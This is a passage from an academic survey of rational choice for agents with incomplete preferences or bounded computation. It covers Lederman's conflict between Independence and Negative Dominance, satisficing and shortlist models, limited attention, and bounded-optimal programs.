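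Having no job is worse than either job in every respect Ines cares about. Surely she doesn't mind whether heads brings her the law firm and tails unemployment, or the reverse. The same holds for the orchestra. By transitivity, she is coin-flip indifferent between the firm and the orchestra, so she can imagine swapping the contents of the left-hand envelope, with the orchestra on heads and the firm on tails. The right-hand envelope then has the same job as the left-hand one, plus £1,000, whichever way the coin fell.

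Lederman has a further reason to distrust the rule that lets Ines take either envelope. His character Mira collects matchsticks and marbles. She values each extra matchstick as much as the last, and likewise each extra marble, and she neither seeks nor avoids risk. On one coin toss, she would lose four matchsticks on heads and win four on tails. On another, she would lose two marbles on heads and win four on tails. The first toss is worth nothing to her on average and the second is worth a marble, so she should prefer the second. But if she can't rank these quantities of matchsticks against marbles, she needn't prefer the second toss's result on heads or on tails, and the rule would let her take the first. Together with the argument about coin-flip indifference, this makes a good case for the right-hand envelope.

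### Independence against Negative Dominance

Anyone who takes the right-hand envelope can still point to a prize in it that beats a prize on the left: the firm with £1,000 is better than the firm without. Lederman found a harder case in which there is no such prize. The conflict is between two principles:

- **Independence.** This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom, which Lederman states for "at least as good as": *f* is at least as good as *g* exactly when mixing each with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves it so.
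- **Negative Dominance.** If an agent strictly prefers *f* to *g*, then she strictly prefers some possible outcome of *f* to some possible outcome of *g*.

Both hold in standard theories with complete preferences. To see how gaps set them against each other, write Mira's gains and losses as pairs, with matchsticks first, so that (0, 0) is what she has now. She would hand over a matchstick for a hundred marbles, but she has no preference between (0, 0) and (4, −2), or between (0, 0) and (−2, 4). She isn't indifferent either. The proof builds up a lottery over those two trades:

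1. A coin toss between (4, 0) and (−4, 0) involves only matchsticks and averages zero, so Mira is indifferent between it and (0, 0). The same is true of a toss between (0, 4) and (0, −4).
2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between (0, 0) and a lottery that gives each of those four outcomes a 25% chance.
3. Improve two of the outcomes. Add four marbles to (−4, 0), making it (−4, 4), and four matchsticks to (0, −4), making it (4, −4). She must prefer the improved lottery to (0, 0).
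4. Regroup the four outcomes. Two of them, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), give her four marbles and differ only in matchsticks, so a coin toss between them is exactly as good for her as their average, (−2, 4). Likewise, a toss between (4, 0) and (4, −4) is exactly as good as (4, −2).
5. By Independence again, the improved lottery is exactly as good as a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). She must therefore prefer that toss to (0, 0).

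Yet she prefers neither (−2, 4) nor (4, −2) to (0, 0), so her preference violates Negative Dominance. Ines faces the same problem when the school scores 4. Compared with the school, the firm is 4 higher on pay and 2 lower on interest, and the orchestra is 2 lower on pay and 4 higher on interest. Given her two utility functions, she prefers a coin toss between the firm and the orchestra to a job at the school, though she prefers neither the firm nor the orchestra to the school.

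The result requires a fairly rich set of outcomes, in which the agent can gain on either dimension at the other's expense and has gaps in its preferences in both directions. It doesn't require Mira's risk neutrality, since Lederman proves versions for agents who avoid risk or care less about each additional marble, provided that every lottery over a single good is exactly as good as some fixed amount of it.

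### What a defender of gaps can give up

Someone who represents preferences by a set of utility functions is committed to Independence, and so will normally reject Negative Dominance. Lederman finds it surprising that Mira must then prefer the toss. She doesn't care about coin tosses for their own sake, and she will end up with one of two trades that she doesn't prefer to what she has. He thinks the average misleads because it leaves out the fact that she will get many marbles only if she loses matchsticks. A toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) has the same average, and there the choice seems easy.

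Francis and Gustafsson think the preference can be explained. In their example, an agent chooses between a sure package of $160,000 with 35 days' holiday and a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less than the sure package in both respects. She could reasonably prefer the sure package to the toss without preferring it to either prize. On their view, Negative Dominance requires an agent to care about overall rankings when what matters to her is pay and holiday. Their explanation works if she should weigh pay and holiday separately across the possible results. Lederman objects that she will receive a whole package, and the example alone doesn't show whether she should weigh pay and holiday separately or compare whole packages.

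If Mira's ranking is complete but indeterminate, her preference for the toss is less mysterious. It may be determinate that the toss is better for her than what she has, even though it is indeterminate whether either trade is better. Lederman regards this as a partial defence, because many people who accept gaps in preference can't use it, since they also accept gaps in what is better.

The other option is to weaken Independence. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with preferring stochastically dominant lotteries and with valuing a lottery at its average whenever the agent can rank all its prizes. Under the resulting theory, the agent should take the right-hand envelope in Hare's case, and Mira may refuse the toss. But the theory has no simple formula comparable to a set of utility functions, and Lederman admits that he can't explain why Independence should fail where it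 does. Theories of risk aversion also reject Independence, but they allow a risk-neutral agent to satisfy it, whereas under this theory even a risk-neutral agent must violate it. Until someone explains why, giving up Negative Dominance looks like the better choice.

An agent with complete preferences avoids the conflict, and Lederman accepts that this counts in favour of completeness, but only slightly, because difficulty in ranking gambles needn't cast doubt on the ranking of their prizes. People disagree about how much a casino bet is worth, but that gives them no reason to doubt that ten one-dollar bills are worth more than nine.

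## The view that choice needs a procedure and no ordering

A partial ordering can leave Ines with several maximal jobs, and then she needs some other procedure to pick one. On a third view, she could choose using that procedure alone. Supporters of this view treat the choice rule as basic and maximising an ordering as only one way to produce it. The view owes most to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1955 that people's limited powers of thought push them towards simpler procedures, and who proposed satisficing as an alternative to maximising utility.

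### Satisficing

An agent who satisfices has an aspiration level, which divides options into those that are good enough and those that aren't. She examines options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. If no option on the list is good enough, she takes the last one. On a list with no end she might search forever, which is a problem for stopping rules. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, cites a 1981 internal study in which American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on their computer screen 53% of the time and a flight from the first screenful almost 92% of the time. To find the best flight, an agent might have to compare each flight with all the others, but she can recognise a satisfactory flight by looking at that flight alone.

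Satisficing sometimes amounts to maximising an ordering. Suppose Ines always considers the firm first, then the orchestra, then the school, and that only the firm and the school are good enough. Her choices from every menu fit the ordering firm, school, orchestra. In general, if the order of search and the aspiration level never change, the matching ordering lists the good-enough options first, in the order she considers them, and then the rest in reverse. But she needn't like the firm more than the school, since she would have taken the school if she had always considered it first.

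If she searches two lists of the same jobs in different orders, she takes the firm from one and the school from the other. A defender of orderings can say that she is indifferent between the two and lets the search order break the tie. This is true but incomplete, because a theory that mentions only the tie can't predict which flight a travel agent will book.

A moving aspiration level causes more trouble. Suppose Ines scores the school at 55, the firm at 65 and the orchestra at 75, and considers them in that order. She starts with an aspiration level of 70 and lowers it by 10 each time she turns a job down. If only the firm and the orchestra make offers, she rejects the firm and takes the orchestra. If the school makes an offer too, she rejects it, lowers her level to 60, and takes the firm. Her choices violate contraction consistency, because she takes the firm from all three jobs but not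 from the firm and the orchestra alone. No ordering without ties can reproduce these choices. An ordering that ties the firm and the orchestra is compatible with them, but only in the way that complete indifference is compatible with any choices.

### Rational shortlists

Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, study agents who apply two criteria in a fixed order. The agent first removes every option that another option on the menu beats on the first criterion. She then removes every remaining option that another remaining option beats on the second. If this leaves exactly one option from every menu, the rule is a rational shortlist method.

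In their example, an arbitrator must pick one of three ways of dividing some goods. Compared with y, division x makes someone better off and nobody worse off. No other pair can be ranked this way. By his standard, y is fairer than z, and z is fairer than x. He considers fairness only among the divisions left after the first comparison, which are x and z.

| Menu | Left after the first criterion | Choice |
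|---|---|---|
| x, y | x | x |
| y, z | y, z | y |
| x, z | x, z | z |
| x, y, z | x, z | z |

His choices from pairs form a cycle. They also violate contraction consistency, since he chooses z from all three options but y when x is removed. The procedure explains this switch, because only x was keeping y off the shortlist. Each criterion is reasonable by itself, and fairness here could even be a complete ordering (y, then z, then x). The cycle arises because the first criterion leaves some pairs unranked and the second decides between them. If the first were a complete ordering without ties, the second would never be needed.

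Cycles of this kind are common in experiments. Manzini and Mariotti mention one in which 64% of the subjects had at least one cycle among only three options. They also mention an experiment on grey jays, in which every bird preferred one raisin 28 cm down a tube to two raisins at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, yet none preferred the single raisin to the three. A bird would behave like this if it chose a much larger pile when there was one, and the nearer pile otherwise. Whether a trader could exploit an agent with a shortlist depends on how the agent handles a series of choices.

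An observer can test for a shortlist without knowing the criteria. Manzini and Mariotti prove that a rule that takes exactly one option from each menu is a rational shortlist if and only if it satisfies two conditions:

1. Expansion: an agent who chooses an option from each of two menus also chooses it from the menu that combines them.
2. Weak WARP: if the agent chooses *a* over *b* when they are the only options, and also chooses *a* from some larger menu containing *b*, then she doesn't choose *b* from any menu in between.

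WARP, Samuelson's "weak axiom of revealed preference", would forbid Ines to choose *b* from any menu containing *a* once she had chosen *a* from a menu containing *b*. For rules of this kind over finitely many options, it is equivalent to contraction consistency. Under the weak version, she may choose one option over another when they are the only two, then reverse that choice when the menu is larger. But if she takes the firm over the school, and takes the firm again from a list of ten jobs that includes the school, she can't take the school from a shorter version of that list that still includes the firm.

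A shortlist must satisfy Weak WARP. When the agent chooses *a* over *b* as a pair, one of her two criteria ranks *a* above *b*. If the first criterion does, it eliminates *b* from every menu that contains *a*. If the second does, nothing in the larger menu beats *a* by the first criterion, because she chose *a* from it. So *a* also survives the first round on every menu between the pair and the larger one, and eliminates *b* in the second round if *b* is still there.

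To prove the converse, Manzini and Mariotti construct two criteria from the agent's choices. The first places *a* above *b* if the agent never chooses *b* from a menu containing *a*, and the second places *a* above *b* if the agent chooses *a* when those are the only two options. For the arbitrator, the constructed first criterion places *x* above *y*, as his own does, but it also places *z* above *x*. The constructed criteria produce all four of his choices, but they differ from the criteria he used.

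The two conditions rule out many patterns of choice. Suppose a commuter takes route B when the only alternative is A, and when the only alternative is C, but takes A when all three are open. No shortlist can produce this. Because B wins both pairwise choices, neither A nor C can remove it by the first criterion. Either could remove it by the second only if B had not already removed that route by the first, but B must have done so if the second criterion favors that route over B. Adding more criteria doesn't help. With three options, there are 24 rules that pick one option from each menu of two or three. Orderings without ties produce six of them. Shortlists produce those six and another six in which the pairwise choices form a cycle. In the other twelve, as in the commuter's case, one option wins both its pairwise choices but isn't chosen from all three.

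### Lists and memory

Satisficing depends on the order in which options appear, so a rule defined on menus can't describe it fully. In 2006 Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant proposed a model of choice from lists, in which a rule assigns to every finite list one of the items on it. The choice may depend on the order of the items and on repetition. Under one such rule, the agent keeps a current favourite and replaces it only if a later option is better by some margin. Under another, the agent picks the product it has seen advertised most often. Rules defined on menus are the special case in which neither order nor repetition matters.

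Salant measures how much memory such rules require. He models the agent as a machine whose only memory is its current state, one of a finite number. It examines the items on a list one by one, and after each it either stops or moves to a state that may depend on the item. When it stops or the list ends, its choice depends only on its state and the last item it examined. The complexity of a rule is the number of states in the smallest machine that can carry it out.

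A satisficer needs one state, because she only has to remember that she hasn't stopped yet. Every rule that needs only one state is also a form of satisficing. Maximising an ordering of *n* options without ties takes *n* − 1 states, so with a thousand possible flights a maximiser needs 999 states and a satisficer needs one. If Ines ranks the orchestra first, the firm second and the school last, she needs one state for having seen nothing better than the school and another for having seen the firm. She needs none for the orchestra, since she can stop there.

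Salant also proves that any rule with fewer than *n* − 1 states is sensitive to order, even on some lists of two. Suppose a rule makes the same choice from (*a*, *b*) as from (*b*, *a*), for every pair. It can stop immediately at no more than one option, since otherwise it would choose whichever of two such options came first. Two other options, *a* and *b*, also can't lead to the same state. If they did, and the rule chose *a* from the pair, it would output *a* whenever it read *b* in that state. It would then output *a* from the list (*b*, *b*), which doesn't contain *a*. So each option except perhaps one needs its own state.

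This result complicates the claim that procedures are easier than orderings. A rule that ignores the order of the list and doesn't maximise a preference ordering needs more than *n* − 1 states. The arbitrator's shortlist is such a rule, so he needs at least three states to handle lists of x, y and z, whereas someone with a preference ordering needs two. The procedures that save memory are those whose results depend on the order of the list. But Salant's measure doesn't count other kinds of effort, such as comparing two flights or finding out which flights exist. And if a search engine has already sorted the list by the agent's ranking, maximising takes no effort.

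Some experimental evidence supports treating memory as the scarce resource. In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, subjects did repeated-choice tasks in which the best procedure was moderately complex. Most used simpler rules that needed fewer states, and often got worse results. When a computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the best procedure.

### Limited attention and several orderings

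Other theories keep orderings but don't let a single ordering determine every choice. In the model of limited attention that Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay published in 2012, the agent has a complete ordering but applies it only to the options she notices. Removing an option she doesn't notice can't change which of the others she notices. A 2017 variant deals with menus so large that they overwhelm her. It requires instead that if she notices an option on a large menu, she still notices it when other options are removed.

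*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) shows that both versions can account for a cycle like the arbitrator's. Applied to his case, the first version could have him rank z above x and x above y, but overlook z when the menu contains only y and z, and overlook y when it contains all three. Under the second version, he could rank x above y and y above z, but notice only z when the menu contains x and z or all three. The same four choices therefore fit both a ranking with z at the top and one with z at the bottom.

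Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, instead let the ordering vary from menu to menu. They ask how many orderings an observer needs so that each choice is the best option on its menu according to at least one of them. For *n* options, *n* − 1 orderings are always enough. If *b* is an option that the agent doesn't choose from the full menu, the observer can use one ordering for each other option, with that option first and *b* second. When the agent chooses something other than *b*, the ordering headed by that option accounts for the choice. When she chooses *b*, the menu must lack at least one option, and *b* is the best available option in the ordering headed by the missing one.

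With y as *b*, the arbitrator's choices require two orderings. The ordering x, y, z (from best to worst) accounts for his choices from {x, y} and {y, z}, and the ordering z, y, x accounts for the other two. Kalai and colleagues also show that some choice rules need the maximum of *n* − 1 orderings.

### Selection functions

A menu lists what is available but leaves out how the agent's actions lead to it. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, define choice rules on something richer. If *X* is the set of actions and *R* the set of outcomes, a decision context is a function *p* from *X* to *R* that gives the outcome of each action. A selection function takes the whole function *p* as its input and returns the set of actions that the agent finds acceptable. In symbols, its type is

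(*X* → *R*) → 𝒫(*X*),

where 𝒫(*X*) is the collection of all subsets of *X*. Maximising is one example. If outcomes are numbers, it returns every action *x* for which *p*(*x*) ≥ *p*(*x*′) for all other actions *x*′. If outcomes have only a partial ordering, the corresponding function returns the actions that lead to maximal outcomes. A diner who always orders the second most expensive wine also has a selection function, though she isn't maximising price.

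The extra generality matters when the agent cares about how an outcome comes about. Suppose three judges choose between contestants A and B by majority vote, and the first judge wants only to have voted for the winner. Her context *p* gives the winner *p*(*x*) for each vote *x* she could cast. If the other two judges both vote for A, then A wins whatever she does, and only a vote for A satisfies her. If the other two disagree, her vote decides the contest, so either vote satisfies her. Her selection function returns the votes *x* for which *p*(*x*) = *x*, called the fixed points of *p*.

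No ranking of the contestants captures what the judge wants. An economist could assign a utility of 1 to backing the winner and 0 to backing the loser, and treat her as maximising that. But the economist then has to work out the result of each vote in advance and write it into the outcomes, a task that the selection function leaves to the judge. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2018) extends the approach to several interacting agents. In its framework, a modeller can change one player's aims without rebuilding the rest of the game, and can write the whole game as a computer program.

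### Whether such theories explain anything

Critics can fairly say that selection functions in general explain no choices, because there is one to fit every possible pattern of behaviour. The objection also applies to multiple orderings, since *n* − 1 of them can fit any pattern, though a rule that needs only two out of a possible twenty at least has a short description. Hedges and colleagues offer a language for stating theories of choice and don't try to say which theory suits which case. By contrast, choices can refute the shortlist theory, and the commuter's choices do.

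Until recently, few people had checked how well the data support such theories. The tests require a lot of computation. With four options, a brute-force test of shortlisting on one person's choices would have to check more than seven million pairs of criteria, and a test of limited attention some 630 million combinations of orderings and attention patterns. Akgün and Gerasimou used constraint programming, which discards impossible combinations in bulk as it searches. They applied it to two experiments in which members of a knitting website chose among dresses or among ponchos, with a knitting pattern as the reward. An ordering without ties fitted the choices of 195 of the 277 people choosing among dresses and 169 of the 336 choosing among ponchos. The table covers the remaining people and compares them with simulated agents that chose at random.

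| Model | Dresses: people fitted | Dresses: random agents fitted | Ponchos: people fitted | Ponchos: random agents fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | 4.9% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Limited attention (2012) | 91.5% | 36.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Limited attention (2017 variant) | 62.2% | 34.7% | 62.3% | 20.9% |

The 2012 model of limited attention fits every poncho buyer and also every random agent, so the critic is right about it on those data. The experiment left out all menus of three ponchos, which gives the model more freedom. Shortlisting is much harder to satisfy by accident, but it fits few people. An ordering plus a few mistakes does better than either model. For almost everyone in the table, changing one or two choices would produce an ordering. Random choice would be unlikely to come so close for 68% of them in the dress experiment and 80% in the poncho experiment. These results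 support the claim that procedural models can be tested, but they are poor evidence that many people use these particular procedures.

The evidence from choices between lotteries is more favourable. In *A Random Rule Model*, Seror (2026) assumes that people switch between twelve simple rules, such as taking the lottery with the better worst outcome, or always taking the one on the left. Each rule has a weight that depends on features of the two lotteries, and a rule counts only if it favours one of them. If rules with a total weight of 0.5 favour the left-hand lottery, rules with a total weight of 0.3 favour the right-hand one, and the rest favour neither, the model predicts that 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of people will choose the left-hand lottery.

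Seror fitted the model to thousands of pairs of lotteries and tested it on other pairs. Its mean squared error was 0.0117, compared with 0.0222 for a neural network built on expected utility and 0.0114 for the best model, a flexible mixture of theories. Seror then shuffled the data to remove any pattern. The model's twelve rules fitted the shuffled data no better than a constant guess, while the mixture fitted it about five times better than a constant. The rules also worked well on a separate set of experiments, where the mixture did much worse.

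That answers the objection that a set of procedures can fit anything. Still, the rules "always pick left" and "always pick right" together carry about half the total weight, which suggests that many of the online subjects weren't paying attention. Without those two rules, the model's error rises to 0.0201, only slightly lower than the expected-utility network's. Much of the model's advantage therefore comes from allowing for people who barely looked at the lotteries.

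The critic's other argument is about welfare. Someone who wants to choose on the arbitrator's behalf needs to know what would be good for him, or at least what he prefers, but z is his best option under one account of his attention and his worst under the other. The problem is worse in real data. On average, 1,932 combinations of ordering and attention pattern fitted each dress buyer whose choices the 2012 model could explain. Akgün and Gerasimou cut this to about eight by discarding a combination whenever another had the same ordering but assumed the person noticed more. Treating the odd choices as mistakes instead left an average of about one and a half orderings per person.

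The critic is mostly right on this point, because an adviser can seldom tell what an agent values from a procedure inferred from choices alone. But an ordering inferred from choices can also mislead the adviser, as Ines's would if she always considered her options in the same order and took the first that was good enough.

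## The view that bounded agents optimise under constraints

Someone who chooses by a procedure can still ask whether another procedure would serve her better. Supporters of a fourth view answer this with a utility function. They assume that the agent ranks every outcome, and they look for the action or procedure that gives her the most utility, taking into account the resources that computation uses and the limits on it. On this view, Ines has a utility for every job, and her trouble is that finding the best one takes time.

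The standard theory deals badly with the cost of thinking, because it requires agents to choose as if they had already done every relevant calculation. Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) begins with a problem that Savage raised in 1967. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would need to calculate that digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a case in which the theory gives an agent no reason to calculate. She can turn left, turn right, or sit down to calculate which turn is better. The theory's idealised agent already knows the result, so if the calculation takes any effort, she does better by turning at once.

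### Charging for computation

I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of deliberation. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, make this precise by having the agent choose a Turing machine, which then produces the action. In their example, the agent receives a number and must say whether it is prime. She wins $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. Without a computer, many people would pass on all but the simplest numbers.

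Let *t* be the input (here the number) and *s* a state of the world, which covers everything else the agent is unsure about. On input *t* in state *s*, machine *M* produces the action *O*(*M*, *s*, *t*) and has the complexity *C*(*M*, *s*, *t*), which might be its running time or its use of memory. The agent should choose the machine with the highest value of

Σ Pr(*s*, *t*) *u*(*s*, *t*, *O*(*M*, *s*, *t*), *C*(*M*, *s*, *t*)),

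where the sum runs over all states and inputs.

In a simplified version of the example, the agent gets 10 for a right answer and 1 for passing, but loses 10 if the machine takes more than 2^20 steps (about a million). Suppose she is sure that a machine always answers correctly, but thinks it has a probability *p* of finishing in time. The expected value of running it is 10 − 10(1 − *p*) = 10*p*, so she should run it if *p* is above 10% and pass otherwise.

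If she could choose a machine after seeing the number, the best choice would be either one that always prints "prime" or one that always prints "not prime". She can't tell which, because she doesn't know whether the number is prime. Halpern and colleagues represent her ignorance with mathematically impossible states, such as one in which 91 is prime or one in which a machine halts sooner than it would.

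Some apparent biases look sensible once we account for the time and effort that thinking takes. Suppose Ines is guessing whether the orchestra will keep its grant, and she starts at even odds. Each article she reads points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others, and a correct guess is worth 1. She decides in advance how many articles to read, then follows the majority.

| Articles read | Chance of a right guess | Net value at 0.03 per article | Net value at 0.05 per article |
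|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.670 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.694 | 0.634 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.687 | 0.587 |

She should read three articles at the lower cost and one at the higher cost, and ignore the rest. An observer would think she gives too much weight to first impressions. Halpern and colleagues explain polarised opinions in a similar way. Two people with slightly different starting beliefs may see the same evidence in the same order and reach opposite conclusions, because one of them becomes confident enough to stop reading before the evidence starts to favour the other side.

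The model also assigns value to information that is worthless by the usual measure. Suppose a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits contains a secret worth $1,000,000 to the agent. She can't infer anything about the secret from the first 20 digits, so learning them doesn't raise her expected utility in the standard theory. But learning them cuts the number of combinations she might have to try from about a trillion to about a million.

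### The best program for a given machine

Good's standard requires the best sequence of computations for each decision. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), object that finding this sequence is often harder than making the decision. They ask instead which program would do best on a given machine. Let *L*_M be the set of programs that machine *M* can run, and let *p*(*E*) be the probability that the agent will face environment *E*. The value *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the utility of everything that happens when program *l* runs on *M* in *E*. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

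*l*_opt = argmax over *l* in *L*_M of Σ *p*(*E*) *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*),

which means whichever program makes the sum largest.

This formula needs no separate penalty for thinking time, because delay already affects the outcome. A chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out still loses. Russell and Subramanian's standard is stricter than computability, since the machine must produce the right output at the right time. The utility function in the formula is the designer's objective function, and the program itself needn't contain any utilities.

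Russell and Subramanian find the best program for a simple mail-sorting machine. The machine has several procedures for reading zip codes, and it must act on its best answer so far when the next letter arrives. Suppose a fast procedure takes 2 seconds and yields an expected reward of 0.2, a medium one takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and a slow one takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. If the next letter will arrive in exactly 8 seconds, the best program runs only the slow procedure.

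If the next letter is instead equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slow procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time and is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the fast procedure and then the medium one is worth 0.25, because the machine has the fast answer if the letter arrives between 2 and 7 seconds and the medium answer if it arrives later. No program does better, although the medium procedure alone does equally well. A sequence had a clearer advantage in a simulation with 40 neural networks to choose from. With the same computing power, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network when letters arrived at the most productive rate.

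Exact optimality is hard to prove for more complicated agents, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. Let *V**(*l*, *M*, *n*) be the lowest value that program *l* achieves in any environment of complexity *n*. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every *n* greater than *n*₀,

*V**(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *V**(*l*′, *M*, *n*),

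where *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster. In sufficiently complex environments, a fixed increase in speed is then enough to make up for any flaws in the program.

A single program can meet this standard whatever the deadline. It runs a series of programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. If each of those programs is optimal for its own deadline, the series can match a program built for the actual deadline by running on a machine four times faster. Rounding the deadline up to the next power of two at most doubles the time needed, and running all the earlier programs at most doubles it again.

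### Charging for information

Another way to model an agent's limits is to charge for departures from habit. Let *p*₀(*a*) be the probability that an agent would take action *a* by default. She chooses new probabilities *p*(*a*) to maximise

Σ *p*(*a*) *U*(*a*) − (1/β) Σ *p*(*a*) ln(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)).

The first sum is her expected utility. The second, called relative entropy, measures how far she departs from her default, and 1/β is the price of each unit of departure. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, finds the maximum by calculus. At the best set of probabilities, *U*(*a*) − (1/β) ln(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)) must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. Solving for *p*(*a*) gives

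*p*(*a*) = *p*₀(*a*) exp(β*U*(*a*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose one action has utility 1 and the other 0, the agent is equally likely to take either by default, and β is 2. She takes the better action with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. Her expected utility, minus the penalty for departing from her default, is then about 0.72. It would be 0.65 if she always took the better action and 0.5 if she followed her default. If her default gave the better action only a 10% chance, she would take it about 45% of the time. As β grows, she comes closer to always taking the better action, and as it falls towards zero, her choices approach her default. Her utility function is complete throughout, so her occasional choice of the worse action isn't evidence of a gap in her preferences.

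*Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) defends a cost of this kind on the grounds that any real decision-maker is a physical system, so processing information always uses resources. Bhandari applies the formula to consumers. In standard theory, once consumers are compensated for lost purchasing power, a rise in the price of tea changes the demand for coffee by as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes the demand for tea. Economists take this symmetry as a sign of utility maximisation. Bhandari derives it for consumers at any finite β, and the proof still works if an arbitrary function replaces their utility function. If the proof is right, finding the symmetry in data would be only weak evidence that consumers maximise utility.

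The information cost penalises departures from habit, but it doesn't count computational steps. To apply the formula exactly, someone must know the utility of every action and add up all the terms in *Z*. For Ines's contract with a hundred yes-or-no clauses, that could mean 2^100 terms, so the calculation may be intractable.

### Resource-rational analysis

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use constrained optimisation to explain how people think, in a method they call resource-rational analysis. A researcher specifies the problem that a mental ability solves, lists the algorithms that the brain could plausibly run, and estimates the resources each one uses. She then finds the algorithm with the highest expected utility after subtracting the value of those resources. If people behave differently, she revises her assumptions and repeats the analysis. Like Russell and Subramanian,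 Lieder and Griffiths restrict the available procedures, but they also count the resources a procedure uses against it. The philosopher Thomas Icard has also argued that models of rational thought should use a standard suited to computationally bounded agents, and has illustrated this with a measure of resource use borrowed from thermodynamics.

A researcher who can keep revising the assumed penalties for time and error can probably make almost any behaviour look optimal, so the method needs predictions about how behaviour changes when those penalties change. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested two such predictions in 2018. People who estimate a quantity often start from some number and don't adjust it enough. If they stop because further adjustment isn't worth the time, they should adjust less when the penalty for time is higher and more when the penalty for errors is higher. Two experiments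 confirmed both predictions.

### Deciding how long to deliberate

Ines also has to decide how long to compare the jobs, then how long to think about that decision, and so on. Gilbert Ryle raised this kind of regress in 1949. People do stop after finitely many steps, and *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) discusses what makes it rational to stop. The regress makes it awkward to model bounded agents as optimisers. If an agent chooses actions imperfectly because choosing better takes more time and thought, it seems odd to assume that she chooses her decision procedures perfectly.

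Lipman gives the example of an agent who can take $100 or gamble on a given 500-digit number. The gamble pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. Lipman builds up a model of her situation in stages:

1. The model lists her two actions and her uncertainty about which is better.
2. It adds procedures that might reduce this uncertainty, such as testing the number on a calculator.
3. It adds her uncertainty about those procedures, such as whether the calculator can handle 500 digits.
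4. It adds ways of reducing that uncertainty, such as buying a book of algorithms, and so on.

The regress ends if the model reaches a fixed point, where another round would add nothing. The model then includes her uncertainty about every option and every option for reducing that uncertainty. Lipman proves that a fixed point exists, provided there is some limit (which may be infinite) on how many aspects of her uncertainty one computation can draw on. The finite stages don't always lead to it, because a procedure that uses one computation from every stage belongs to none of them. Lipman therefore uses infinite ordinal numbers to continue the construction beyond the finite stages. This isn't necessary if there are finite limits on the number of steps in a procedure, the possible results of each computation, and the aspects of uncertainty it uses. A bounded agent plausibly meets these conditions.

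Only the theorist has to go through these stages. The agent chooses the option that seems best to her, and her options now include every kind of further thought. Lipman concludes that a theorist can consistently describe her as both limited and optimal.

The proof shows that a suitable model exists, but not how to construct it, and it takes as given the agent's perceptions, which may be poor. In Lipman's example of a game with 45,000 strategies, a player will probably notice if the strategy in row 1 is worse than the one in row 2, but may miss this if the better one is in row 20,000. An agent who badly underestimates how long a comparison will take may also deliberate far too long, and Lipman's model would still count her as choosing optimally. The theorem answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the agent will choose well.

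Mongin and Walliser (1988), in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision*, approach the regress differently and, Lipman notes, reach different conclusions. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, adapts their framework to a firm's decision and argues that optimising is sometimes irrational, because its internal costs can be out of proportion to what it achieves. Suppose comparing the jobs takes £200 worth of Ines's time and gets her a job worth £500 more. Finding the most efficient way to compare them would cut this £200 to £150 but would cost £80. She should compare the jobs, but she would lose £30 by optimising her method of comparison.

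A defender could reply that the best overall plan is to leave the method alone. But Ines could identify that plan only if she already knew the £80 and the £50 saving, and finding them out may be costly too. Mongin admits that the conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. The argument is still convincing against the advice to optimise at every level, but it is weaker against the claim that some stopping point would have been best, whether or not the agent could have found it.

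Another way to end the regress is to let someone else do the optimising. Russell and Subramanian's agent only runs its program. The designer has to find that program only once, and the agent may then use it for many decisions. Evolution might do the same for animals. But designers are also bounded. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which of them plays the best chess. They do show that, under certain conditions, a designer can learn procedures from experience and combine them into a program that is probably close to optimal. Evolution can select only among variants that arise, so we have reason to expect it to produce procedures that beat their rivals, but not necessarily the best possible ones.

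Programmers often stop the regress with a simple rule. *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) describes a method that Russell developed with Eric Wefald, in which the agent compares the expected value of further deliberation with that of acting now, and acts once more deliberation no longer seems worthwhile. This is a useful approximation, but Russell and Subramanian see no reason to think such approximations are optimal.

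### Memorised answers

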